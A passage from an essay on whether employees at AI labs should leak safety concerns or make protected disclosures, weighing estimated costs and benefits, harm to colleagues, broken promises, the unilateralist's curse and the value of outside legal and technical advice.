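Some of them have also said things that don't suit their employers. Nanda signed the 2024 letter, and even Achiam wrote that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. People who favour disclosure have interests too. Journalists get stories from leaks, campaigners get attention, and an employee who has already decided to leak will want to believe that there won't be a backlash.

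One reasonable response is to discount the estimates. If the true value of L is half the figure in each row, the leak's score at k = 0.5 rises from −1.2 to +0.4, so bias could well change whether to leak at all. The protected disclosure rises to +1.2 and is still the better option. The leak would score higher only if the estimates of L were more than five times too high. An employee who distrusts everyone's warnings about backlash therefore still has a reason to try the lawful route first, unless she has specific evidence that it won't work.

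### Costs that fall on colleagues

In comments reproduced by thezvi, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, listed the pressures that keep researchers from criticising labs. They included labs' informal powers, such as "firing or otherwise making life harder for your colleagues or collaborators". An insider who is willing to lose her own job may still hesitate to put her colleagues at risk. Nanda had a similar worry, that senior managers annoyed by bad publicity would think worse of safety researchers as a whole.

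The formula adds up these losses as if one person bore them all. Suppose a leak benefits the public by 2 units and harms ten colleagues by 0.128 units each. The total is +0.72, the table's result for a leak at k = 0.8, but the colleagues might reasonably object that nobody asked them. The leaker can reply that nobody asked the public whether it wanted a dangerous model either. That reply is good if the colleagues lose only some convenience, but weaker if they lose the access they were using to make the same model safer, because then the public loses too.

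Saunders proposes a stricter test for companies that take risks with other people's lives, and it seems fair to apply it to insiders too. He would want the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 isn't enough, but 10 might be if the estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten. The leak fails this test at k = 0.8, where its ratio is about 1.6, well within the error of such rough guesses. The protected disclosure also fails, with a ratio of 2.5 at k = 0.5 and about 6 at k = 0.8. But Saunders was thinking of decisions that risk a disaster, and a tenfold margin is probably too much to ask of a lawful report that puts few people at risk.

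An insider usually can't ask colleagues for their consent, because telling them about the plan could make them suspects or accomplices. But she can ask what they think about hypothetical situations before they arise. Saunders suggests that companies consult outsiders in this way, which reveals no secrets. If nearly all her colleagues say they would want someone to leak evidence that executives had lied to a regulator, she has some licence to do that, but she has none if they say they would want any concern to go to the board first.

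### What the rule leaves out

The law matters beyond the penalty it adds to L because it reflects a public decision about who may disclose what. An employee who overrides that decision asks everyone to trust her judgement instead. Her case is stronger when the law has an obvious gap, as it does for dangers that break no rule, and weaker when she hasn't tried an available legal channel.

Promises also matter apart from their consequences. Barnes wrote that she wanted a reputation for keeping the agreements she signed, partly so that labs would trust her with confidential information. A promise to protect a model's design in exchange for access to it deserves more respect than one that OpenAI obtained by threatening to take away a departing employee's shares.

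The formula also omits direct harm to people outside the lab, such as the victims if a leaked test result helps someone build a weapon. And it assumes that backlash occurs only if people blame the safety cause, but managers may restrict access even after a leak that they never trace to anyone.

Trust recovers slowly, and the formula counts a permanent loss the same as a temporary one. Thezvi reports that after the October 2026 dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, argued that embedded evaluators can do their work only if safety researchers have trusting relationships with both executives and the evaluators. She accused OpenAI of destroying that trust, but a leak could destroy it too, and neither side can restore it by apologising.

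This difference is a reason to prefer acts that leave other options open. An employee who makes a protected disclosure can still leak later, but she can't take back a leak. At k = 0.8, disclosing first and leaking only if nothing happens would be worth 1.26 + 0.85 × 0.72, or about 1.87, which is better than either act alone. The calculation assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the other and that there is time for both. If the company guesses who made the report, or plans to release the model tomorrow, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

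### Judging one's own plan

The person making the estimates has usually spent months getting angry about the problem. Saunders writes that people who have put a lot of time and energy into building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, and the same must be true of someone who has spent a year planning a leak.

Even careful and unbiased employees will act too often if any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten people know about a problem, leaking it would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 89%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. An employee who notices that nine equally informed and equally worried colleagues haven't leaked should therefore consider that they may have seen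 a good reason not to. They may also just be afraid, so their silence is weaker evidence against leaking at a company that has recently fired people for talking to outsiders.

An outside opinion helps with both problems. Trade secret law lets her consult an attorney in confidence about a suspected violation. AIWI, which supports AI insiders with concerns, helps them find free legal counsel and says they needn't be in a crisis to ask. A lawyer can tell her whether a report would be protected and whether she has overlooked a legal channel, but probably can't judge whether the model is dangerous. She needs a technical expert for that, one who has no stake in her plan and can legally hear the facts. At present, she may be able to find one only in a government office. Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave if she can't get such a review and no longer trusts her managers.
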